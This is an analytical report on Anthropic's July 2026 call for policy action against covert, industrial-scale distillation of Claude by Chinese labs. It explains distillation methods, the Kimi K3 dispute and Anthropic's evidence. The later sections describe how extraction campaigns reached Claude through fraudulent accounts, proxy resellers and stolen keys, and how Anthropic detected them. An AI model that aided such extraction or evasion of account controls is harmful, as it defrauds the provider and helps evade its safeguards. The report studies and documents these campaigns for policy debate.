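# Anthropic's July 2026 call for government action against model distillation

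## What is distillation, and why was it in dispute in July 2026?

Distillation means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. A company can also distil a competitor's model by sending it many requests and training on the answers, and in 2026 this practice became a dispute between the United States and China. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accuses several Chinese laboratories of covertly distilling Claude on a large scale. On 27 July 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in a post on Anthropic's website for "policy interventions" against "industrial-scale distillation", his phrase for the large-scale, organised collection of a company's outputs to train a rival model without permission.

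His request came during a separate argument over whether Washington should restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Within eleven days, the two subjects had become mixed up. Separating them requires some knowledge of how distillation works.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation trains one language model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Given the text so far, a language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for what comes next. Suppose a large teacher model is given "The capital of Australia is" and assigns 90 per cent to Canberra, 8 to Sydney and 2 to Melbourne, while a small student model assigns 25 per cent to Canberra, 60 to Sydney and 15 to Melbourne. Distillation adjusts the student's parameters, the numbers that training sets, until its probabilities are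 closer to the teacher's.

A trainer who can see the teacher's internal scores can match the whole distribution. Researchers call this white-box distillation. At each position in the text the trainer measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities, most often with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ q(v) log [ q(v) / p(v) ]

Here v ranges over the possible next tokens, q(v) is the teacher's probability for a token, and p(v) is the student's. D is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. In the example D is about 0.95, and training reduces it.

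The student also learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers. Here, the 8 and 2 per cent show that Sydney is a more natural mistake than Melbourne. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), the paper that gave the method its name, uses an example from image classification: a classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it will do so far more often than it mistakes one for a carrot. These small probabilities show how the model generalises. To give them more weight in training, Hinton and his colleagues divided the scores by a number they called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. At temperature 2, the teacher's 90, 8 and 2 per cent become roughly 69, 21 and 10.

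Their first experiment used handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's softened probabilities, its errors fell to 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After a correction for its tendency to predict 3 too rarely, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. Its only information about 3s came from the probabilities the large network had assigned to that digit when shown other digits. The idea is older than the name. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, credits a 2006 work by Bucilua and colleagues, who trained small classifiers on data that larger ones had generated.

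A paying customer of Claude or GPT sees none of these scores. The API, the interface through which software sends requests to a company's model, returns text. So the trainer collects prompts and the teacher's written answers, and trains the student to reproduce each answer token by token. This is black-box distillation, and the quantity it minimises is

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

L is the loss, which training is meant to reduce, and x is the prompt. The token at position t in the teacher's answer is y_t, and the tokens before it are y_<t. Given the prompt and the answer so far, the student assigns probability p(y_t | x, y_<t) to the teacher's next token. The sum covers every position in the answer, and the minus sign keeps the loss from being negative, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. If the teacher wrote "Canberra", the student in the example starts with a loss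 of −log 0.25, about 1.39. When the student has learned to give Canberra a probability of 90 per cent, the loss is about 0.11.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) derives this formula from the white-box one by replacing the teacher's full distribution with one that puts all the probability on the token the teacher wrote. Matching probabilities then becomes ordinary training on example text. A single written answer carries less information than the full distribution, but enough answers together approximate the distribution that the API hides. If someone asks for the capital of Australia a thousand times, and the teacher draws its answers from its own probabilities, about 900 replies will be Canberra and 80 will be Sydney. This method takes many requests, which is why the dispute over distillation so often comes down to how many requests somebody sent.

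Another weakness of training on text is that the student practises continuing only the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own. An early mistake then leads to text unlike any it saw in training. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a remedy that takes little compute. They collected the untrained student's own answers to the same prompts and trained it to prefer the teacher's answers. With OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as teacher and four small open-weight models as students, the method equalled or beat the best existing ones in 15 of 16 comparisons. Because the method used only text from the teacher, hiding the scores doesn't confine a rival to plain imitation.

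The meaning of "distillation" has broadened as the methods have changed. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the term once usually meant training on a teacher's probabilities. It now also covers training on prompts and answers and, where the trainer can get them, on reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer. LawAI also includes using the teacher to grade the student's attempts at problems, with the grades guiding the student's training. A government that wants to restrict distillation has to decide which of these methods to restrict.

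### Permission, and what "open" refers to

None of these techniques is suspect in itself. A lab that distils its own model needs nobody's consent, because it controls both teacher and student. Labs do this because large models are expensive to run and most customers' tasks don't need one. Even Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the February post in which the company accused three Chinese labs of such attacks, calls distillation widely used and legitimate. Its example is that leading labs distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions.

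Distilling another company's model is apparently common too. According to LawAI, Elon Musk testified in *Musk v. Altman* that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". His admission about xAI is stronger evidence than his generalisation, because the admission went against his company's interest while the generalisation helped excuse it. Still, his testimony suggests that the practice is not limited to Chinese companies. Anthropic and the US government object to distillation that is done covertly, at scale and without permission.

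Open weights are a separate matter. A model's weights are its trained parameters, and the developer of an open-weight model publishes them so that anyone can download the model, modify it and run it on their own machines. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that these developers usually don't publish the full training code or data. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and customers reach it through an API or an app. Its owner can cut off a customer or change the safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do either for copies people have already downloaded.

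Distillation is a way of training a model, while openness concerns what the developer does with the model afterwards. American labs distil small models from their own flagships and keep them closed, selling access through an API. A lab that trains on web text and human-written examples and then publishes the weights has made an open model without a teacher. A state could distil a foreign model in secret and never release the result. Openness does affect distillation in one technical respect, because anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher can read its scores and so use the white-box method, which a closed API rules out.

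What brought them together politically was a single model, from a company that had promised open weights and soon faced an accusation of distillation.

### Eleven days in July

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, unveiled Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026. A Reuters dispatch by Acharya and Chiacu (2026) dates the launch to Friday, but Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) appeared on the 16th, hours after the model became available. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. In blind tests run by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred it to every leading American model, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for front-end coding (building web pages and interfaces).

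Some of the alarm about K3 went beyond the evidence. Moonshot acknowledged on its website, CyberScoop reported, that K3 trailed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. At about $12 per million tokens, it cost roughly as much as Anthropic's mid-range models. K3 was billed as an open-weight model, but nobody outside Moonshot could download it during the argument that followed. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, the date it had promised. The programmer Simon Willison gives their size as 1.56 terabytes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

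People in Washington drew opposite lessons from K3. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar" and still an influential adviser, took it as proof that America's own regulation was making it lose the AI race. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quoted him on 17 July blaming "companies seeking regulatory capture", meaning firms that want rules written to keep competitors out. Others in the administration wanted to act against the Chinese models.

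Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) made their plans public on Monday 20 July. Its unnamed sources described several attempts in 2025 to impose what amounted to bans. The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese AI labs on its Entity List of foreign organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under licence. It had also circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. The White House had considered an order allowing American companies to host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who feared harm to innovation stopped all of these efforts. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and supporters of restrictions had a new argument in K3. Axios reported that the administration was "showing signs" that it could ban advanced Chinese models, but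 one of its sources expected slower action through procurement rules, the threat of listings and public pressure on American users.

On Tuesday 21 July Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The administration was still working out what the American standards would be. On Wednesday 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He gave no details of how the government knew. He also praised "legitimate AI distillation" for its part in open innovation, and condemned only the covert, industrial kind. In a post that week Bessent spoke of "IP theft" and said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

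Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interpreted these statements as an attempt to find grounds for action against Chinese companies that would not affect open-weight models in general. If the offence is theft by distillation, the government can punish Moonshot without objecting to open weights. That made distillation far more important politically than it had been a week before, but the case for punishment depended on an accusation for which the public had seen no proof. In its first direct reply, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

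### The industry letter and the accusation

The companies that build on open models, or sell the chips to run them, responded on Friday 24 July with an open letter to policymakers, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, noted that the letter mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. The letter argues that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It acknowledges that developers can't control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find flaws in an open model that they would never see in a closed one. It asks for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared training resources,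 and no "premature restrictions" on open models.

In one paragraph of the letter, the signatories call distillation a widely used technique and warn policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They also accept that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models "raise legitimate concerns", which "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" should address. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found the support for distillation the only surprising part of the letter. The concession about unlawful extraction is at least as notable, because it meant a company could sign the letter and still want action against Moonshot.

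Reports of how many signed vary widely, mostly because the list kept growing. The letter first had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but not OpenAI, Google, Amazon or Anthropic. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend of 25 and 26 July. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, writes that the letter appeared on the 24th with 77 signatories, but its 77 include OpenAI and Google, so the count must come from a later version. Willison reported 235 on 2 August. The copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 as of 3 August, including Amazon but still not Anthropic.

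Anthropic's absence from the letter fed an existing suspicion. On Sunday 19 July, before the letter existed, Sacks had written that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". The next day's Axios report quoted an unnamed source who said that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open-source models. Anthropic has a commercial motive, because it earns its money by selling access to closed models and a free model of similar quality threatens its prices. When Google and OpenAI signed the letter, Anthropic became the obvious suspect. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business.

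The evidence for that charge was thin. The source who described the lobbying named no lab, and Sacks offered only a motive. That motive fits OpenAI just as well, and OpenAI signed the letter, though it too had warned officials about distillation in the days before. Anthropic may also have had other reasons for not signing, most obviously disagreement with the letter's claims about safety. Still, Anthropic had argued for years that powerful open-weight models are dangerous because nobody can recall them, and anyone who knew this could reasonably wonder what the company wanted done about them. Amodei answered on Monday 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and wanted the government to act against distillation instead.

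## What did Amodei ask governments to do?

Amodei asked for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of powerful models. He made the distillation request in one paragraph of his post on Anthropic's website, where he explained why governments should act but said almost nothing about how. Anthropic was more specific in its earlier papers, testimony and letters, but it asked for different things.

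### Two fears and three measures

Amodei built the post around two "nightmare scenarios". In the one that worries him more, an authoritarian government builds AI more powerful than America's and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers China the most capable such threat, though not the only one. In the other, people use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or the models have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers didn't intend.

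Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would not prevent a state from gaining a military advantage or people from misusing the models in attacks. A state can gain that advantage without American customers and without publishing its models. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to China's army and security ministry. He accepted that open weights may carry more risk of misuse than closed ones, because developers lose control of them on release, but he argued that the people who would carry out such attacks are unlikely to be running legitimate American companies.

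Chip controls are Amodei's main answer to the fear of authoritarian AI. He thinks they also reduce misuse indirectly by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law. To address misuse and misalignment, he wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested before release. He didn't say which fear the distillation crackdown addresses, but every reason he gave for it concerns China's position relative to the United States.

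Anthropic's February post on distillation attacks began with a safety argument. It said that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, and that the danger multiplies if a lab then publishes the weights. By July Amodei had dropped this argument, and he called open weights "far less relevant" than the state behind the campaigns (organised efforts to collect a model's outputs for distillation). There is a reasonable case for the change, since safety tests would catch an unsafe model however its developer made it. The change was also convenient, because a complaint about distilled open models in particular would have sounded a lot like a call for the ban he denied wanting.

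### The argument for a crackdown

Amodei's reasoning on distillation runs as follows:

1. More computing power makes more capable models. China can't make enough advanced chips, so without American chips it can't build more powerful models than the United States.
2. Distillation takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch.
3. Distillation therefore lets Chinese labs build better models than their chips would ordinarily allow, and so partly evade the chip controls. It can't bring them level with the United States, but it can bring them within a few months.
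4. An authoritarian state that wants to overtake the United States backs the campaigns. This matters far more than whether the labs publish their weights.
5. Governments should therefore deter the campaigns and leave open-weight models legal.

Amodei's conclusion relies on the claims that China depends on American chips, that distillation saves a lot of computing power, that it has brought Chinese labs close to the frontier, and that the Chinese state backs the campaigns. He offered little evidence for these claims in the post, though Anthropic has said more about them elsewhere.

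The claim about Chinese chip production has the most support. *2028* (Anthropic, 2026), a policy paper published in May, cites an analysis of chipmakers' plans in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, also told a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as China's best domestic ones, and that manufacturers probably made about a hundred times as many of them (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025).

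But Chinese labs also use American chips. Anthropic's May paper described smuggling and cited a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. American rules don't prevent this, because they cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. By Anthropic's account, Chinese labs have kept up through talent, access to American chips and distillation, but the company didn't estimate how much each contributes. If rented and smuggled chips explain most of their progress, ending distillation would slow the labs only a little.

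Amodei gave no figure for the computing power that distillation saves. In February, Anthropic wrote that extracting a model's capabilities at scale requires advanced chips, and concluded that chip controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training. Distillation can use much less computing power than training from scratch and still need a lot. Stricter chip controls would therefore achieve part of what Amodei wants from a separate policy.

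Amodei's claim of state backing is stronger than Anthropic's usual wording. In February the company described some foreign labs as "subject to the control of" the Chinese Communist Party. Chhabra told the senators that Chinese companies must obey national security laws that can compel them to share data and work with the military. A company can be subject to such laws even if the state has not ordered or funded anything it does. The weaker claim is enough to support Amodei's main fear, since a government that can demand a finished model can get it no matter who organised the distillation. The stronger claim matters more if Washington wants to hold Beijing responsible for the campaigns, and Amodei gave no evidence for it in the post.

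Amodei's worst case is a Chinese model more powerful than any American one, but he says distillation can't produce such a model. So it isn't obvious why a Chinese lab a few months behind American labs should alarm him.

Anthropic's other statements suggest two reasons why the size of the American lead matters. The company's *2028* describes a good future in which American models lead by 12 to 24 months, and a bad one in which Chinese models are "only a few months behind", which is about where Amodei thinks distillation can bring them. In the bad future, Anthropic argued, China could gain the advantage by putting its models to military and commercial use faster than its rivals. Amodei gave the other reason in an early 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider for ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months of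 that lead making its own models safe, but in an even race neither side would have time to do so.

Both answers concern the size of America's lead. That makes the case for a crackdown less dramatic than the fear of China overtaking the United States, but easier to defend. Amodei didn't say how much a crackdown would add to the lead. Anthropic estimated in May that action on chips and distillation together might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it didn't say how much of that would come from action on distillation.

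### What the request leaves out

Amodei wrote that "we should have policy interventions to deter this behavior". He named no law to pass or amend, no penalty and no agency to impose one. "Policy interventions" could mean sanctions on Chinese labs, a new criminal offence, mandatory identity checks for customers, or permission for American companies to share information. These measures would affect different people and impose very different burdens.

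Amodei had made a more specific request seven weeks earlier. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that qualified third parties test every model above a threshold of computing power for four named risks, and that the government have the power to block a model that failed. Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing with that essay, but nothing comparable with the distillation request.

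"Industrial-scale" has no threshold either. The best clue to its meaning is how Anthropic used it in February, for three campaigns that ranged from about 150,000 exchanges (each a request to Claude and its answer) to more than 13 million. That range is nearly ninetyfold, so the definition can't depend much on the number of exchanges. Anthropic put more weight on the pattern of huge volumes of repetitive prompts, sent through coordinated accounts and aimed at the few abilities most valuable for training. That description is enough for an investigator to work with, but a law would need a more precise one, especially if it penalized companies.

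Amodei also did not say who he meant by "we." On chips, he clearly meant the United States, which controls the exports. On testing, he wrote that the system would have to be global to be effective, with even the Chinese government taking part. On distillation, "we" could mean Congress, the administration, allied governments or the AI industry.

It is also unclear whose distillation he wants to stop. He asked for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" in general, but his reasons apply only to operations that help an authoritarian state. Elon Musk testified that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. An American company that did this on an industrial scale would break its rival's terms without helping China. A rule based on Amodei's wording would cover that company, even though his reasoning would leave it to the civil courts.

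Amodei's objection to distillation applies equally to open-weight models and to models that are never released, such as one that only the Chinese army uses. TNW's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) summarised his position more narrowly, as opposition to open weights that developers build by "stealing" from closed models.

The post's clearest hint about a remedy is Amodei's statement that "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" should deal with concerns about distillation. He called this the same measure he had already described. The phrase comes from the industry letter that Nvidia published, but the signatories reserved such frameworks for "unlawful" extraction and contrasted them with "sweeping restrictions" on distillation as a technique. Amodei left out the word "unlawful". The difference is small if existing law already forbids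 what the Chinese labs are said to have done. If it doesn't, Anthropic needs new law, while a signatory of the letter could say that the existing rules are enough.

In a footnote to the distillation passage, which PPC Land paraphrases, Amodei explained why Anthropic wants help. The company bans accounts it catches distilling Claude on an industrial scale, but it can often identify them only after they have collected a great deal, and the operators use large, shifting sets of fake accounts. He concluded that no company can solve this alone. This is a good reason for companies to share what they know and for governments to make sharing easier, but a weaker reason for penalties, which depend on knowing who was behind the accounts.

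### What Anthropic had asked for before

Amodei wrote that he and Anthropic had "consistently advocated for" all three measures, but their record of advocacy on distillation is short. As late as October 2025, Amodei (2025) defended the company's policy on China in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* without mentioning distillation. The most concrete requests date from May and June 2026. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet measured and asked Congress for two changes, according to a summary by the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).

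| Date | Document | Addressee | Request on distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Amodei's interview with Schneider | ChinaTalk's audience | Better technical detection and monitoring |
| 21 October 2025 | Statement by Amodei | The public | None |
| 2 December 2025 | Testimony by Chhabra | A subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee | Consider steps to restrict access to frontier models, across the industry, for companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern |
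| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic's post on distillation attacks | Industry, policymakers and the "global AI community" | "Rapid, coordinated action", with no legal measure named |
| 14 May 2026 | Anthropic's paper on 2028 | Congress and the executive branch | Punish and discourage distillation attacks; clarify in legislation that they are illegal; help labs share intelligence with each other and the government; restrict access to models |
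| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic's letter, as summarised by RANE | Two US senators | Limit China's access to advanced computing power through export controls; clarify antitrust rules so that labs can share information on detecting and preventing attacks |
| 10 June 2026 | Policy essay by Amodei | Policymakers, mainly American | None |
| 27 July 2026 | Amodei's post for Anthropic | An undefined "we" | "Policy interventions" to deter industrial-scale distillation; "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" |

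In early 2025 Amodei talked about distillation as a technical problem. When Schneider asked about it in an interview, Amodei mentioned reports that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had distilled an OpenAI model, but said he hadn't looked closely at the evidence and couldn't tell whether they were accurate. He hoped researchers would develop a statistical test that compared two models' outputs to show whether one had learned from the other. He expected distillation to remain "an ongoing issue", like other problems in cybersecurity. In the same interview, he specifically asked the government to ban sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip that the rules then still allowed.

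The first request to government in this record came in December 2025. Chhabra told the senators that Chinese labs were using distillation to "freeload" on American investment, and asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to frontier models across the industry. Anthropic had already refused since September to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and Chhabra said that, to the company's knowledge, no other frontier developer had gone as far. An industry-wide rule would have made Anthropic's competitors give up revenue from these companies too. The policy also seems unlikely to work without such a rule, since a lab that Anthropic turns away can go to another American company.

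Chhabra wanted to keep Chinese companies from using American models, whereas the reported ban that critics accused Anthropic of wanting would have kept American companies from using Chinese ones.

The May paper went furthest. In it, Anthropic asked Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that the company didn't think existing law was clear enough. It also welcomed a House committee's unanimous vote to advance the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill, which Amodei did not name in July, would set up a process for identifying, publicising and punishing foreign entities behind such attacks. *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, gives the committee vote as 43 to 0.

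In June the proposed remedy moved back towards restricting chips. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, urged Congress to penalise China's behaviour through "export controls on advanced American compute", according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). China would lose access to hardware as a penalty for taking models' outputs. Anthropic may have proposed this indirect penalty partly because current export rules don't cover taking the outputs. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told Osmonbekov that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model".

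In his policy essay, dated the same day as the letter, Amodei backed two bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, MATCH and OVERWATCH. He made no request about distillation, which suggests he considered it less important than chips, at least until Kimi K3 made it the main subject of debate in Washington.

Anthropic has been very consistent on chips. Amodei's denial about open weights also fits his earlier statements. He told Schneider in early 2025 that whether a model's weights are available is mostly "a red herring", and that what matters is how powerful the model is. His critics could fairly quote his qualification that he wouldn't want China to get a very powerful model through either theft or an open release. That is an objection to releasing some models, but it falls short of a ban on all open-weight models.

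The word "consistently" overstates Anthropic's record on distillation. Anthropic first asked for government action on it less than eight months before the July post, and the remedy it requested changed almost every time. None of the requests contradicts another, and a company that kept finding larger campaigns would naturally ask for more. But the May paper and the June letter explain what Anthropic wants Congress to do about distillation more fully than Amodei's post does. "Consistently" doesn't perfectly describe Anthropic's position on mandatory testing either. Amodei said in June that Anthropic had earlier concluded that transparency laws were the right approach, and had only now decided that it was time for binding rules.

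One of the June requests was already before Congress when Amodei wrote the July post. On 23 July four members introduced a bill to let AI companies share information about security threats, including distillation, without breaking antitrust law. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), the announcement from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists Google among the endorsers but not Anthropic. That is weak evidence that Anthropic opposes the bill, because the bill offers the kind of protection the company had requested six weeks earlier. Amodei didn't mention the bill four days later, when he was looking for examples of measures he supported.

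Anthropic's most visible lobbying step after July was again about chips. In September it decided to leave the Information Technology Industry Council, a large trade association, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The council had urged Congress to remove three export-control bills, including MATCH and OVERWATCH, from the annual defence policy bill.

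## Whom does Anthropic accuse, and on what evidence?

Anthropic has accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, SenseTime, Xiaomi and Zhipu. It named them in its February 2026 post, its June letter to senators, and a September threat report, published six weeks after Amodei asked for a crackdown. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic's own records. There is good evidence that most of these companies used Claude on a huge scale through accounts they had no right to use. The evidence is much weaker for two claims that mattered more in Washington: that Moonshot used Claude Fable to build Kimi K3, and that the Chinese state backs the campaigns.

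### The three disclosures

In February Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, which targeted agentic coding (writing software over many steps with little supervision) and the use of software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges covered a wider range of abilities, including data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. Later in its campaign, Moonshot also targeted Claude's reasoning traces.

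DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, at about 150,000 exchanges, but its requests were more unusual. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria so that the grades could guide its own model's training. It also asked for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to teach its models to steer conversations away from forbidden subjects.

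Anthropic gave no dates for these campaigns, but it caught MiniMax's while the campaign was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The June letter concerned Alibaba alone. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The operators targeted Claude's software engineering and agentic reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, which cites a copy of the letter that Bloomberg had seen. Anthropic's count for Alibaba over those six weeks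 or so was far higher than the total for all three labs in its February post.

Anthropic published its threat report on 10 September, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Most of the report is about hacking, fraud and other misuse. The distillation part of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers all seven companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What the company sought or did |
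|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long agentic tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces; Claude's answers to Moonshot's own customers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces; Claude's answers to DeepSeek's own customers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, grading and cleaning of training data, cybersecurity skills |
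| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Claude's versions of conversations that users had held with Xiaomi's models |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude, which it bought from data vendors |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Exchanges passing through a proxy service that it secretly owned |

These counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them. But the periods differ so much in length that the totals don't reliably show who was most active. DeepSeek sent about 860,000 requests a day during its two weeks in July, more than three times Moonshot's average. At that rate, it would have passed its February total in just over four hours.

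The totals also include uses of Claude other than collecting training examples. Zhipu used most of its traffic in one ten-day period to clean up outputs it had already collected. Alibaba's engineers used Claude to help build their internal systems, and Moonshot and DeepSeek passed Claude's answers on to customers. Anthropic labels every total "distillation attacks" and doesn't separate these uses, so the figures are a better measure of unauthorised use of Claude than of how much training data each lab obtained.

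Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba, 28.8 million and 151 million, overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so they can't simply be added. The combined total is between 151 and 180 million, depending on how many of the 28.8 million fell in the last nine days of April.

The later count is still surprisingly large. The June figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if all the exchanges in the June figure took place in May or early June, the later count includes another 122 million in the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its traffic after Anthropic wrote to the senators, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

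The campaign may have grown, and the June count may also have been too low. Anthropic reported a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so the campaign could have grown that much. It also described two main pools of accounts, and wrote that Alibaba quickly switched to the second when Anthropic banned the first. If Anthropic connected the second pool to Alibaba only after writing the letter, the June count was too low. If the campaign really grew, the public accusation had no visible effect on Alibaba, which matters to anyone who hopes such accusations will deter the labs.

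### How the labs reach Claude

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese lab needs an intermediary, usually a proxy service known in the trade as a "transfer station". The service spreads the lab's requests over accounts it controls, sends them to Claude directly or through a cloud company that offers it, and returns the answers. The services open accounts under false identities and pay with fake or stolen cards. Some use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. In February Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

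The services exist to serve those unrelated customers. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, draws on Zilan Qian's ChinaTalk profile of this grey market. Students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China pay for access to American models, often at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. The services can offer such discounts partly because they use free sign-up credits and split one subscription among several people. They also sell Chinese model makers the logs of their customers' requests and Claude's answers.

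A lab can therefore train on Claude's answers without sending Claude a request, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. The exchange counts don't include purchased logs, so the labs may have more of Claude's output than the counts indicate. But Uren reports that some services charge for a frontier model and secretly use a cheaper one, so a lab that buys logs can't be sure that Claude wrote all of them.

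Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect exchanges for training. That is plausible, but Uren's account of the market suggests another motive, since reselling American models in China is profitable in itself.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also got prompts from their own customers, by silently forwarding some of their requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests, the vast majority to Claude's Opus models, and saved at least some of the results for training. If that pace was typical, forwarded requests made up about an eighth of Moonshot's traffic to Claude.

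Similarly, Xiaomi saved its users' conversations with its MiMo models and later replayed them to Claude to generate training data, but Anthropic found no sign that users saw Claude's answers. Most of this traffic began just as a free trial of one MiMo model was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect conversations, but the timing fits equally well with Xiaomi running an ordinary promotion and then using the data it had.

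The forwarding also affects how people judge the Chinese models. A user who is impressed by an answer from Kimi may be crediting Moonshot for Claude's work, as 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*.

### How Anthropic identified the labs

Proxy services exist to hide who is asking, so Anthropic's accusations depend on how well it can see through them. It has described five kinds of evidence, mostly in the February post:

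- **IP addresses**, the network addresses that requests come from. Accounts that look unrelated may share them. They reveal little about the lab when a proxy stands in between.
- **Request metadata**, the technical details that travel with a request. Anthropic says that these led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that in Moonshot's case they matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- **Payments.** DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods.
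- **Timing.** DeepSeek's accounts sent requests in synchronised patterns, and MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's public product plans.
- **Reports from partners.** In some cases other companies had seen the same actors behaving the same way on their own platforms.

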